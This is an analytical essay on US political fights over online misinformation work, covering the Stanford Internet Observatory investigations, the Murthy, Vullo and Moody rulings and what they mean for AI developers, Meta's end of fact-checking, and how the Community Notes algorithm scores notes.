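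Stanford damaged its own defence by overstating it. Its fact sheet says that the partnership made no recommendations to platforms about what they should do. But *House Judiciary Chairman Jim Jordan Demands Stanford Turn Over Documents*, an article on Michael Shellenberger's website Public, quotes messages in which the partnership did make recommendations. In one, it told Facebook, Reddit and Twitter, "we recommend it be removed from your platforms." The companies were free to ignore that advice. But Stanford, which was accused of a cover-up, had published a denial that its own tickets contradicted, and Jordan's side has used it ever since.

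### The Judiciary Committee's demands

The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan, first wrote to researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington, Clemson University and the German Marshall Fund. Stanford did not hand over what the committee wanted, so Jordan issued a subpoena on 12 April 2023, with a deadline of 28 April. It covered every communication between the observatory and any company about the "accuracy or truth of content". Because the observatory studied online rumours, this included a large part of its work.

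Stanford's response left out the Jira tickets. The university's lawyer had explained that the tickets concerned only a research project by Stanford students, according to a letter Jordan sent him on 1 June (House Judiciary Committee, 2023). Jordan replied in the letter that government bodies and platforms had sent and received information through the same system, and he gave Stanford until 5 p.m. on 14 June to produce everything. The committee published the threat of enforcement on the day of the letter, in *Chairman Jordan Presses Stanford on Subpoena Compliance for Censorship Investigation* (2023).

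Jordan was right that the tickets were more than students' coursework, since company staff read and replied to them. But he misused one of his main pieces of evidence, the partnership's statement that Twitter, Google, Facebook and TikTok had each responded to at least 75% of the tickets that tagged them. He quoted it to show that platforms had moderated posts because of the tickets, when a "response" meant only that the company had confirmed it was looking into the matter.

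The committee also questioned researchers in private, including Stamos in June 2023. It asked him about a ticket from the day after the 2020 election, which concerned a tweet about mail-in ballots in Georgia. The organisations that could see the ticket included a CISA task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group*. Twitter later took the tweet down.

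On 6 November 2023 the House Judiciary Committee released the ticket data and a staff report titled "The Weaponization of 'Disinformation' Pseudo-experts and Bureaucrats". Jordan later said the committee had found that the partnership laundered government censorship requests so that officials at CISA and the State Department could silence people covertly.

Jordan's committee named undergraduates and graduate students in its requests and published their names, which put them at risk of threats, according to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*. The partnership had itself listed its student contributors in its final report, but at the time no congressional committee was accusing them of taking part in a censorship scheme.

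### Whether federal agencies used the researchers

Much of Jordan's case rests on the partnership's own words. The partnership explained in its final report that rumours started by Americans lay largely outside the government's authority, partly because of the First Amendment, and that this left a "critical gap for non-governmental entities to fill". The researchers meant this as a reason for the project, but Jordan reads it as an admission that officials who could not lawfully police Americans' speech had helped to set up a private body that would report it to the platforms.

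Several facts support him. The observatory consulted CISA before it launched the partnership. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose job was to counter foreign propaganda, was among the groups that reported tickets. According to court filings cited in the committee's letter, CISA received an email about one ticket and forwarded it to Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. A platform employee who opened a ticket could find officials and researchers discussing the same post, and might well have wondered whether it was safe to ignore them.

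The University of Washington answered that CISA did not found, fund or control the partnership, and did not send it any content to analyse. Stanford says that its only federal money was a National Science Foundation grant of $748,437, which it applied for and received after the 2020 election and did not spend on that election or the Virality Project. Some of the University of Washington's researchers, however, had grants from the foundation while they were working on the partnership.

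The tips from election officials also look less sinister in detail. Officials reported, for example, an email that impersonated a federal election agency and asked Arizona voters for their Social Security numbers, and a fake Kentucky election website. DiResta says the partnership invited both national party committees to send tips. The final report lists the Democratic committee among the groups that did so, but not the Republican one.

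This evidence supports a narrower charge than Jordan's. Federal officials advised on the project and could see some of its tickets, and at least one federal office reported posts through it. That was careless, given how little authority those officials had over domestic speech. But the partnership's analysts found most of the rumours themselves, and the platforms turned down most of their reports. Both facts make it unlikely that the project was a system for passing on government orders.

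The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, also objected to the investigation itself, although it shares Jordan's dislike of government pressure on platforms and has called official attempts to label misinformation a free-speech nightmare. FIRE's *Statement on congressional letters and subpoenas to researchers studying ‘misinformation’* urged the committee to withdraw its subpoena. It relied on *Sweezy v. New Hampshire*, a 1957 case about a state's investigation of a scholar's teaching, in which the Supreme Court warned that scholarship cannot flourish in an atmosphere of suspicion. Researchers who expect Congress to read their correspondence will avoid controversial subjects, and FIRE thought the committee should find another way to investigate the government.

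FIRE's argument is most persuasive about the observatory's research, such as its study of how rumours turn into larger stories. It is weaker about the tickets, because in sending them the researchers took part in moderation as well as studying it. Congress had a legitimate interest in whether federal officials took part too, but the committee could have investigated much of this through the agencies' own records, without demanding everything the observatory had ever written to a company about whether something was true.

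### The end of the observatory's election work

Stamos left his post as director in November 2023, the month of the staff report. In June 2024 Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the observatory down. DiResta had left the week before, after the university did not renew her contract. A third employee's contract was expiring, and others on the team of eight had been told to look for jobs elsewhere. The observatory would not research the 2024 election or any later one.

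By then conservative groups had sued the observatory and its researchers three times, and Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal defence. One suit, *Hines v. Stamos*, was in federal court in Louisiana. AFP reported that anti-vaccine campaigners had brought another in Texas, claiming the researchers had repeatedly flagged their posts as misinformation.

Stanford strongly denied that it was dismantling the observatory. It said that the work would continue under new leadership, including the research on child safety, an academic journal and an annual conference on trust and safety. Jeff Hancock, a communication professor who had been the observatory's faculty sponsor, took over what was left. Stanford's list was accurate, but it included only work that Jordan had not attacked and left out the election research. According to a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), the partnership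 had already finished its work after the 2022 election.

Musk commented, "Progress." Jordan wrote "Free speech wins again!" on X. His committee's account called the news a "BIG WIN" and claimed credit for it, listing the subpoena, its enforcement and the Stamos interview.

Money played some part, though it is hard to say how much. The newsletter *Public* reports that Frank McCourt, a donor to the Stanford centre that housed the observatory, had cut off its funding. It quotes an unnamed blogger who wrote that the observatory had other funding, but that some staff took McCourt's decision as a sign that Stanford had lost interest in their work. This is thin evidence from a campaigner against the observatory. Even if it is true, it doesn't show whether McCourt was reacting to the campaign.

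Jackson (2024) puts most of the blame on the university in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*. Researchers and funders told him that charitable foundations had supported the field better than expected, but that universities had become afraid to. Some universities declined to raise money for this kind of research, and some warned scholars that the university might not be able to pay their legal costs. A few of those scholars then left finished work unpublished. Only about a dozen prominent researchers had been named in lawsuits, but the possibility of being next deterred many others.

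Jackson's explanation fits Stanford fairly well. Stanford is one of the richest universities in the world and could have kept paying lawyers. DiResta is grateful that it fought the cases in court, but says it didn't want to fight in public as well. A small group that wasn't central to the university had become a constant source of legal bills and hostile headlines, and Stanford could stop much of that by letting a few contracts run out. If this explanation is right, Jordan and the plaintiffs caused the closure, though neither had the power to order it.

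### Why the University of Washington's centre continued

The Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington, Stanford's main academic partner in 2020, came under similar pressure but continued its work. Jordan's committee also wrote to the center's researchers and interviewed Kate Starbird, a co-founder of the center and a defendant in *Hines v. Stamos*. When The Washington Post described the field in September 2023 as buckling under legal attacks, Starbird replied, "We're not buckling and won't be bullied."

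Starbird was less defiant when the committee asked her about threats. She said that if she had children she would no longer be doing this work, and that she worried about her students, who could see what was happening to her. The centre survived, but the campaign could still have affected it by pushing students towards safer subjects, and nobody can count how many made that choice.

The most likely reason for the difference is who ran the two groups. Three professors had founded the Washington centre and led its part of the election work, and a university can't easily remove professors for research that a congressman objects to. The observatory depended much more on employees like DiResta, whose contracts Stanford could choose not to renew. The University of Washington also defended its researchers early and in detail, publishing a point-by-point rebuttal in March 2023, though Stanford defended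 its own to some degree with its fact sheet. The Washington centre had also not yet faced the government's most direct form of pressure, because federal agencies did not start cancelling grants across this field until 2025.

### Jordan's later demand to Stanford

Jordan continued to scrutinize Stanford after it ended its election work. On 22 October 2025 he wrote to Hancock, by then head of the university's Cyber Policy Center, about a meeting the center had hosted on 24 September. Regulators from Australia, Britain, Brazil and the European Union attended. The main speaker was Julie Inman Grant, the Australian eSafety Commissioner, whose office had earlier made X disclose how many safety staff it had cut. According to Public, a whistleblower had given Jordan's investigators the agenda, and McCourt's institute had paid for the event.

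Jordan accused Stanford of working with "foreign censorship officials" to get around the First Amendment. He told Hancock to preserve all records on the subject and to hand over documents, emails and text messages by 5 November. His underlying worry is reasonable. The First Amendment doesn't bind an Australian regulator, and Inman Grant has argued that governments may order a platform to remove content worldwide, which would include posts Americans can legally write and read. But regulators don't need Stanford's permission to issue such orders, and universities routinely hold meetings with foreign officials. There were no tickets this time, so if hosting a meeting is grounds for demanding private messages, FIRE's objection applies with more force than it did in 2023.

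Jackson had predicted something like this in June 2024, when he warned that giving way would encourage opponents whom no concession would satisfy.

### *Hines v. Stamos*

The lawsuit continued for two years after the observatory's election work ended. America First Legal, a group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, had filed it on 2 May 2023, three weeks after Jordan's subpoena. The plaintiffs were Jill Hines, who helped run a group called Health Freedom Louisiana, and Jim Hoft, the founder of The Gateway Pundit. They said the researchers had conspired with the government to censor them on Facebook and Twitter, and asked for damages on behalf of everyone in the same position, a group they estimated at millions of people.

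The case went to Judge Terry Doughty, who was also hearing *Murthy v. Missouri* and was openly sympathetic to the censorship claims. In December 2024 he refused to dismiss the suit and allowed discovery, in which each side must give the other documents and testimony. He limited it to whether his court could hear the case. America First Legal announced the decision under the word "VICTORY", and one of its lawyers said the documents would show the active steps the researchers took to censor citizens.

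The documents showed very little of this. On 1 July 2026 Doughty dismissed the whole case for lack of standing, meaning the plaintiffs couldn't show an injury that the defendants had caused and a court could remedy. DiResta, a defendant, quotes his conclusion that discovery had "confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for saying either project had coerced a platform into censoring Hines or Hoft.

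Hines's material had appeared in only one ticket across both projects. Someone outside the partnership had sent it a list of pages that included hers, and an analyst found nothing about elections and marked the ticket as out of scope. When Facebook restricted her group soon afterwards, it cited its own rule against inauthentic behaviour. Hoft had slightly more evidence. Nineteen tickets contained material from The Gateway Pundit, and the partnership had passed some of them to platforms, which sometimes replied that the posts broke no rules. Twitter suspended his account in February 2021, months after the partnership had stopped tracking rumours, and he found no evidence linking the suspension to the partnership's work.

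This is strong evidence against the idea of a mass censorship programme, because the plaintiffs had chosen the court, had a receptive judge and got to see the records. It doesn't rebut everything Jordan alleged, because Doughty was deciding whether these two people could sue these researchers and didn't need to decide how far federal officials may go in pressing a platform directly.

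## Murthy v. Missouri and the law on government pressure

Besides *Hines v. Stamos*, the suit against private researchers, Judge Doughty heard a larger case against the federal government. Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of officials and agencies on 5 May 2022, accusing them of pressing social media companies to remove lawful posts. Five users joined the suit that August: Jill Hines and Jim Hoft, who later sued the Stanford researchers too, and three doctors who had questioned lockdowns and vaccine mandates, including Jay Bhattacharya. The case began as *Missouri v. Biden* and reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*, named after Vivek Murthy, Joe Biden's Surgeon General.

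The plaintiffs' best evidence concerned the White House. The opinions in the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) describe how Biden aides Rob Flaherty and Andy Slavitt complained to Facebook in the spring of 2021 about posts that discouraged vaccination. Slavitt wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it." When Facebook explained that a Tucker Carlson video didn't qualify for removal, Flaherty answered, "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." In July Biden told reporters that the platforms were "killing people." Days later his communications director said the White House was reviewing Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from lawsuits.

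Other agencies applied less pressure. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent platforms examples of false claims, and platforms often asked it to check others. CISA, the election security agency, forwarded other people's reports of election rumours, usually with a note that it would not reward or punish platforms for how they handled the reports.

### The injunction and its narrowing

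On 4 July 2023 Doughty issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. He barred the officials from urging, encouraging, pressuring or inducing platforms "in any manner" to remove protected speech, so the order covered private persuasion as well as threats.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that reviews Doughty's decisions, narrowed the order. It removed the State Department and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and limited the ban to coercion and "significant encouragement". The court defined coercion as hinting at punishment for a company that refused, and significant encouragement as taking active, meaningful control of the company's decisions. The judges thought that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably done both, and that the CDC and CISA had probably done only significant encouragement.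 The narrower order still protected every user of every platform. The Supreme Court suspended it while considering the case.

### Why the plaintiffs lacked standing

On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that none of the plaintiffs had standing to seek an injunction. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority.

Standing depends on whether the defendant caused the harm and whether a court order could remedy it, as in *Hines v. Stamos*. Both were hard to show here because the platforms had restricted the posts, but the plaintiffs were suing only the officials. The plaintiffs also wanted an order covering future conduct, so they had to show that the harm was likely to happen again. Barrett combined these requirements into one test, under which the plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk that at least one platform would soon restrict at least one plaintiff's speech because of at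 least one defendant's actions.

Past restrictions mattered only as evidence about the future, and Barrett accepted them as evidence only if a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on the same topic. Suppose Twitter hid someone's post about masks in February, and the CDC wrote to Facebook about vaccines in March. An order forbidding the CDC's letter would not have helped the person who wrote about masks.

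The Fifth Circuit had treated the government as one body and the platforms as another, and reasoned that years of government pressure had contributed to every removal. Barrett objected that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate. Facebook, for example, announced stricter Covid-19 rules in early February 2021, before the Biden White House began contacting it.

She then went through the plaintiffs one at a time. Hoft blamed FBI warnings about hacked material for Twitter's action against a post about Hunter Biden, but his brother had written the post, and Twitter had applied its rule against sharing intimate images without consent. One of the doctors complained about LinkedIn, but nothing in the record showed that the White House had ever contacted LinkedIn. Louisiana pointed to a state representative's post about children and the vaccine but never said when Facebook acted against it.

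Hines came closest to showing that government pressure led Facebook to restrict her. In May 2022 Facebook restricted her account for sharing an article about heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers, a little over a year after the CDC had warned the company about unsubstantiated claims of side effects. But the CDC's examples didn't include heart inflammation, and Facebook had been reducing the reach of her pages since October 2020. Barrett acknowledged that Hines might have one or two usable links between the government's communications and Facebook's restrictions.

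Even those links weren't enough, because she also had to show that the pressure would continue. By the time she joined the case in August 2022, the White House's messages about Covid-19 had become rare. Facebook was still restricting her posts in the spring of 2023, as the government was ending its pandemic response, so an order against officials probably wouldn't have changed what Facebook did.

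The plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear others whom the platforms had silenced. Barrett replied that this would let any user sue over the removal of anyone else's posts.

### The disputed findings and the dissent

Barrett wrote in a footnote that many of Doughty's factual findings "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous." Doughty had found that Twitter set up a streamlined process for the White House's censorship requests, but the emails he cited were about an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had told an official which portal to use for similar problems. His evidence that officials had demanded censorship included statements by members of Congress, who weren't defendants in the case. He also wrote that Facebook had agreed to censor posts that broke none of its rules, but Facebook had said that certain posts didn't qualify for removal but did qualify for milder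 measures.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, avoided most of these problems by focusing on Hines, Facebook and the White House. He argued that Hines did not need to match each removal with an email, because the pressure had changed Facebook's rules and the rules then governed her posts. In an earlier census case, the Court had let states sue over a citizenship question because some households would predictably refuse to answer it, and it had not asked which ones. Alito thought Facebook's response to the White House was just as predictable.

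Alito had good evidence that the pressure worked. After Biden's "killing people" remark, a Facebook employee wrote that the company had "bigger fish" to fry with the administration, such as a dispute with Europe over data transfers, and suggested looking for ways to seem responsive. Facebook then adopted new rules in August. A Facebook executive also said the company had removed posts saying that the virus came from a laboratory because it was under pressure from the administration and others to do more. Alito added that the threats had no end date, so Facebook had no reason to think they had lapsed when the emails stopped.

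Barrett answered that Hines had not claimed most of the links Alito drew, and that Facebook had begun acting against her before Biden took office. Alito seems right that the White House influenced Facebook's rules in 2021, and Barrett accepted that the government had played a role in some moderation decisions. Her argument is stronger on the remedy, since Facebook kept enforcing its rules long after the officials had lost interest.

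### What the ruling left undecided

The majority did not decide whether anyone in the Biden administration had violated the First Amendment, or whether the Fifth Circuit had defined coercion correctly. Free Press, an advocacy group that welcomed the result, acknowledged this. Justice Barrett observed that platforms consulted outside experts, but only as evidence that they made their own decisions. Free Press read this as indicating that platforms should be free to consult them.

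Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, drew the opposite lesson, that challenging "backdoor censorship just got a lot harder." That is true of suits by users who want an injunction. Barrett noted that if the plaintiffs had sought damages, the question of who caused their past injuries would have been "the whole ball game". They would still have had to prove that the government caused those injuries, but not that the pressure would return.

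### The 2026 consent decree

The case went back to Doughty, who let the plaintiffs look for more evidence of standing. The government then adopted the plaintiffs' position when President Trump, on his first day in office in January 2025, signed an order accusing the Biden administration of censoring Americans through social media companies. Bhattacharya left the suit that spring because he had become director of the National Institutes of Health, one of the agencies he was suing. Martin Kulldorff, another of the doctors, left in March 2026 for a post in the NIH's parent department.

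The remaining parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*. Doughty approved it, according to Particle's *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*. It is much narrower than the order he had issued in 2023:

| | Injunction, July 2023 | Fifth Circuit's version | Consent decree, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
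| Who must obey | White House, Surgeon General, CDC, FBI, CISA, State Department, allergy institute | White House, Surgeon General, CDC, FBI, CISA | Surgeon General, CDC, CISA |
| What they may not do | Urge, encourage, pressure or induce removal | Coerce or significantly encourage removal | Threaten punishment to get posts removed; direct or veto moderation decisions |
| Whose posts it protects | Everyone's | Everyone's | The plaintiffs' |
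| Which platforms | All | All | Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn, YouTube |

The decree lasts ten years. Officials may still give platforms information, and may say a post is wrong if they don't threaten the platform. The decree's injunction does not cover the White House, whose emails were the core of the case.

The Louisiana Attorney General said that the state can enforce the settlement against the federal government, but its power to do so is slight. A plaintiff must first give the agency fifteen business days to fix the problem. After that, the judge can only order the agency to withdraw the offending statement and declare it void.

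Senator Eric Schmitt, who had brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general, claimed in his office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. But the parties agreed that the decree admits nothing beyond what its text explicitly states, and the text makes that claim only by quoting Trump's order. The government's lawyers had little reason to object to the quotation. A White House spokesman told The Daily Signal that the pressure campaign was among the Biden administration's most egregious acts of corruption. Because the two sides already agreed, their settlement is poor evidence of what happened in 2021.

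### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Most of what the decree forbids was already unlawful. On 18 March 2024, the day it heard *Murthy*, the Supreme Court also heard *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), a case about gun advocacy and insurance. It decided *Vullo* unanimously in May.

Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. It was investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members, some of which illegally covered intentional crimes. According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018, two weeks after a school shooting in Florida, and told them she would be less interested in unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The NRA said Lloyd's agreed. The case was at an early stage, so the justices had to assume that this account was true.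 They held that, if it was, Vullo had violated the First Amendment.

Under Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion in NRA v. Vullo, an official may criticise a speaker as harshly as she likes and urge others to cut ties with the speaker, but she may not use the power of her office to punish or suppress the speech. The test is whether a reasonable person would understand her words, in context, as a threat of government action meant to do that. Judges consider her tone, her authority over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive. An offer to overlook offences can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. The fact that some of the NRA's insurance was illegal did not excuse Vullo.

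Flaherty's rudeness alone would probably count as persuasion under this approach. Slavitt's remark about options is closer to coercion, because the White House could support antitrust cases or changes to Section 230. Alito would have treated the whole campaign as coercion, but the majority did not decide the question.

The NRA could sue because it alleged that one official, Vullo, made a request to an insurer at one meeting and that the insurer promptly complied. The NRA also sought damages, but the justices left open whether Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law was already clear.

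### A platform's right to choose

The third ruling, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (1 July 2024), concerned government pressure to keep posts up rather than remove them. In 2021 Texas had forbidden large platforms to remove or demote posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had passed a similar law. The Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts because they had considered only the main feeds and not the laws' effect on other services, such as direct messages.

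Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless explained that the main feeds count as editorial judgement because the company selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. Texas wanted to correct what its politicians saw as a bias against conservatives, but Kagan wrote that a state may not alter private speech to get a better balance of opinion. Only five justices joined all of this guidance, and Thomas called it unnecessary to the decision.

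Kagan's majority opinion in Moody v. NetChoice left open whether its reasoning covers feeds that respond only to what users click on. It also left room for regulation with aims other than balancing the viewpoints on a platform. EPIC, a privacy group, stresses that states can still regulate curation for a valid reason.

### What the rulings mean for an AI developer

None of the three cases involved a chatbot, but *Moody* is the most useful to an AI content policy team. A state law requiring every model to give conservative and liberal arguments equal space would fail under Kagan's reasoning if a model's answers count as the company's own expression.

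It is uncertain whether a chatbot's answers count as the company's protected expression. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Barrett readily accepted that protection covers an algorithm that carries out a choice people have made. She was less sure about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leaves the tool to determine what is hateful. A chatbot's answer can be even further from a human decision, because its developers often can't say why it produced particular words. A company that writes detailed guidance on abortion and tests the model against it therefore has a stronger claim to protection than one that accepts whatever training produces. *Moody* would probably help an AI safety team less, because a law requiring tests for help with making pathogens aims to prevent deaths rather than to balance opinion.

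*Vullo* would protect a developer if an official threatened to investigate it unless its model gave kinder answers about the president. The developer could point to the threat against itself and wouldn't have to guess how another company would react. The same rule should apply if the official pressured the developer's cloud provider or bank. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that punishing a speaker through its business dealings may be better treated as retaliation, the theory Anthropic later used against the Pentagon. But Vullo was a regulator, and her case doesn't settle how freely the government may choose its own suppliers.

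*Murthy* matters most when a developer gives in to government pressure. The developer's users would then have to show which official pressed which company about which subject before the model changed. Facebook users usually learn that a post has been removed, but nobody tells chatbot users that the answers have changed. Safety staff who lost their jobs after such pressure would also struggle to prove that it was the cause, since their employer could say it was saving money. The law is therefore most useful to a company willing to challenge the pressure, and Sotomayor noted that intermediaries are often unwilling because they care less about the speech than the speaker does.

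### The retreat before the ruling

Much of what the campaigners objected to had stopped by the time they lost in the Supreme Court. The CDC ended its meetings with platforms in March 2022. CISA stopped forwarding reports in mid-2022, and the government told the Court it would not start again for the 2024 election. Twitter had cut its moderators. News that Stanford was giving up election research came in the same month as the ruling.

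The lawsuit did not cause all of this retreat. The CDC's meetings ended before the states sued, and Barrett thought officials wrote less often about Covid-19 because the pandemic was fading. CISA's decision came around the time of the suit, so the case may have contributed to it. The retreat also helped the government win, because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the pressure was continuing.

Although the plaintiffs lost, their lawsuit forced the government to hand over emails that officials had sent to the platforms. Alito wrote that the pressure campaign came to light only through a congressional subpoena and the plaintiffs' demands for documents. The campaigners could keep using the emails after the injunction was gone.

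## Meta's end of third-party fact-checking

Emails disclosed during *Murthy v. Missouri* suggest that Facebook changed its Covid-19 rules in 2021 partly to satisfy the Biden White House. On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Donald Trump returned to office, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would stop paying outside news organisations in the United States to check posts for falsehoods and would let users write corrections instead. No court or agency had ordered the changes, which pleased Trump.

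### How the programme worked

Facebook started third-party fact-checking in December 2016, after heavy criticism for spreading false news during that year's presidential election. PolitiFact was one of the first partners. By January 2025 Meta had contracts with ten organisations in the United States and similar arrangements in about 119 countries, according to Poynter (2025). Poynter is a journalism institute that owns PolitiFact and runs the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checkers for the programme.

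Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes the procedure, which still applies outside the United States. Meta's software looks for posts that are probably false, using signals such as users' reports and comments that express disbelief. Fact-checkers can review these posts or find others themselves. They call sources, consult public data or authenticate images, and then give the post a rating. Meta decides what each rating does:

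| Rating | Consequence |
|---|---|
| False or Altered | Warning label, large cut in reach, no recommendations, no use in ads |
| Partly False | Warning label, smaller cut in reach, no recommendations, no use in ads |
| Missing Context | Label, no recommendations, no use in ads |
| Satire or True | No label or restriction |

Software also labels identical or nearly identical copies, so one rating can affect many posts. An account that repeatedly shares posts rated False or Altered faces penalties for 90 days. Facebook moves all of the account's posts lower in other people's feeds, and a page can no longer advertise or earn money, according to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*.

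The fact-checkers could not remove anything, and Meta says it doesn't remove posts just because of a rating. Meta also limited what they could check, exempting opinion and anything politicians said.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, nevertheless told Fox News that the programme had become "essentially a censorship tool". Poynter published the reply that fact-checkers "never censored anything" and that Meta "always held the cards". Meta did make the decisions, but a fact-checker who chose "False" knew that the post would lose much of its audience. A small publisher that lost its Facebook income for three months would hardly care whether Meta or the fact-checker had made the final decision. Kaplan's complaint is strongest for posts that nobody had checked yet, because Meta could push suspicious posts down the feed before a fact-checker reviewed them.

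Some evidence suggests that the ratings reduced the spread of false stories. A researcher from Sciences Po, a university in Paris, worked as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP for 18 months, starting in December 2021. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, he collected data on 944 false stories that his colleagues reviewed. His team compared the stories AFP had checked with similar ones it had not, and found that fact-checking could reduce a story's reach. Some of the reduction may have come from users' own choices rather than Meta's demotions. The comparison may also be imperfect, because AFP left some stories unchecked when it couldn't find definitive evidence against them, and those may spread differently from plain hoaxes.

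### Zuckerberg's letter and the January announcement

Mark Zuckerberg began his public retreat before the 2024 election. On 26 August, two months after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Murthy*, he wrote to Jim Jordan, whose committee had been investigating Meta as well as Stanford. Information Age quotes him as saying Biden officials "repeatedly pressured" his staff for months in 2021 to censor posts about Covid-19, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and promised to push back if it happened again. He also said decisions to remove content were ultimately Meta's own, according to DW's *Zuckerberg* (2024).

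Jordan's committee celebrated the letter as an admission that Facebook had censored Americans. The letter added little to the emails that Justice Alito had already quoted, but the company had handed over those emails unwillingly, and now its chief executive was making the same complaint voluntarily.

In the letter, Zuckerberg also wrote that Facebook had been wrong to reduce the reach of the New York Post's October 2020 story about Hunter Biden's laptop while it waited for fact-checkers to assess it. He said Meta no longer demoted posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers. Meta had therefore already addressed the strongest complaint about the programme before deciding to end it.

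In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, the video that announced the January changes, Zuckerberg (2025) complained that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship. In response, Meta would end fact-checking and drop some of its restrictions on discussing immigration and gender. Its software would search only for illegal material and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. Facebook and Instagram would recommend more political posts. The staff who wrote the rules and reviewed content would move from California to Texas, where Zuckerberg thought people would worry less about their bias.

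He acknowledged the company would catch less harmful material but said it would also remove fewer innocent people's posts. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, at first welcomed Meta's admission that its software made many mistakes. It noted reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. But EFF also counted fact-checking among the tools a platform can use without censoring anyone. It published a separate response to the new hate-speech rules, which allow users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill.

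Meta began testing Community Notes, which are corrections written by users, in the United States in March 2025. Three weeks later, the first notes appeared and Meta ended its American fact-checking programme.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes began at Twitter in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Meta built its own system on the code that X has published. A contributor writes a note of up to 500 characters with a link to a source. Other contributors rate it helpful or not helpful. The system looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, because a plain vote count would let the side with more contributors decide which notes were published.

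Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the method that Twitter used. The model tries to predict every rating, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful:

predicted rating = baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline is how readily contributors in general call notes helpful. The rater term is higher for someone who approves of more notes. Viewpoint scores can be positive or negative, and the product of the rater's score and the note's score raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The note term is the helpfulness that the other terms don't account for.

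Only the note term determines the note's status. Twitter's 2022 version showed the public any note with a term of at least 0.40. It labeled notes at −0.08 or below "not helpful" and those in between "needs more ratings".

The model starts with only the ratings, with no labels for who is conservative, and adjusts all its numbers until its predictions are as close as possible to the ratings people actually gave. Contributors who keep agreeing with each other end up with similar viewpoint scores.

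Suppose a post claims that murders in a city have doubled, and ten contributors rate two notes on it. Five of them have a viewpoint score of +1 and five have −1. To keep the sums simple, the baseline is 0.2 and every rater term is 0. Note A accuses the post's author of frightening voters, and only the +1 group finds it helpful. Note B gives the police figures, and everyone finds it helpful. These numbers fit the ratings exactly:

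| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Prediction for the +1 group | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 1 |
| Prediction for the −1 group | 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.2 + 0.8 − 0 = 1 |
| Shown to the public? | No | Yes |

If another 45 people from the +1 group vote for Note A, its approval rises from 50% to 91%, but its note term stays at 0.3 because its viewpoint score already accounts for their support. Twitter's earlier rule selected notes with at least 84% approval, so it would have picked Note A.

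If only the +1 group rates a note, and everyone in it finds the note helpful, the ratings alone can't show whether the note is good or merely partisan. The note term and the viewpoint score must add up to 0.8, but any split would fit. The model therefore penalizes large numbers, and penalizes the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoint score. The total penalty is smallest when the note term gets only a sixth of the 0.8, or about 0.13, so the note stays hidden until people from the other side support it. The penalties would also slightly lower the note terms in the table, without changing either result.

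Twitter also ignored notes with fewer than five ratings and ratings from people who had rated fewer than ten notes, and it excluded raters whose early votes often differed from the eventual result. Like Twitter, Meta requires ten ratings before a contributor's votes count, but it hasn't given an exact threshold for publishing a note.

The score measures agreement rather than accuracy, so the model treats a correct note about vaccines like Note A if one side refuses to accept it. A published note also has much weaker consequences than a fact-checker's rating had. Meta promises in *Community Notes* that a note won't limit who can see a post or how widely people can share it.

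### What the notes have achieved

Notes change readers' minds. In April 2022 Twitter's researchers surveyed 15,935 users about potentially misleading tweets and chose at random who would also see a note. People who saw a note the algorithm had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet. The researchers found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

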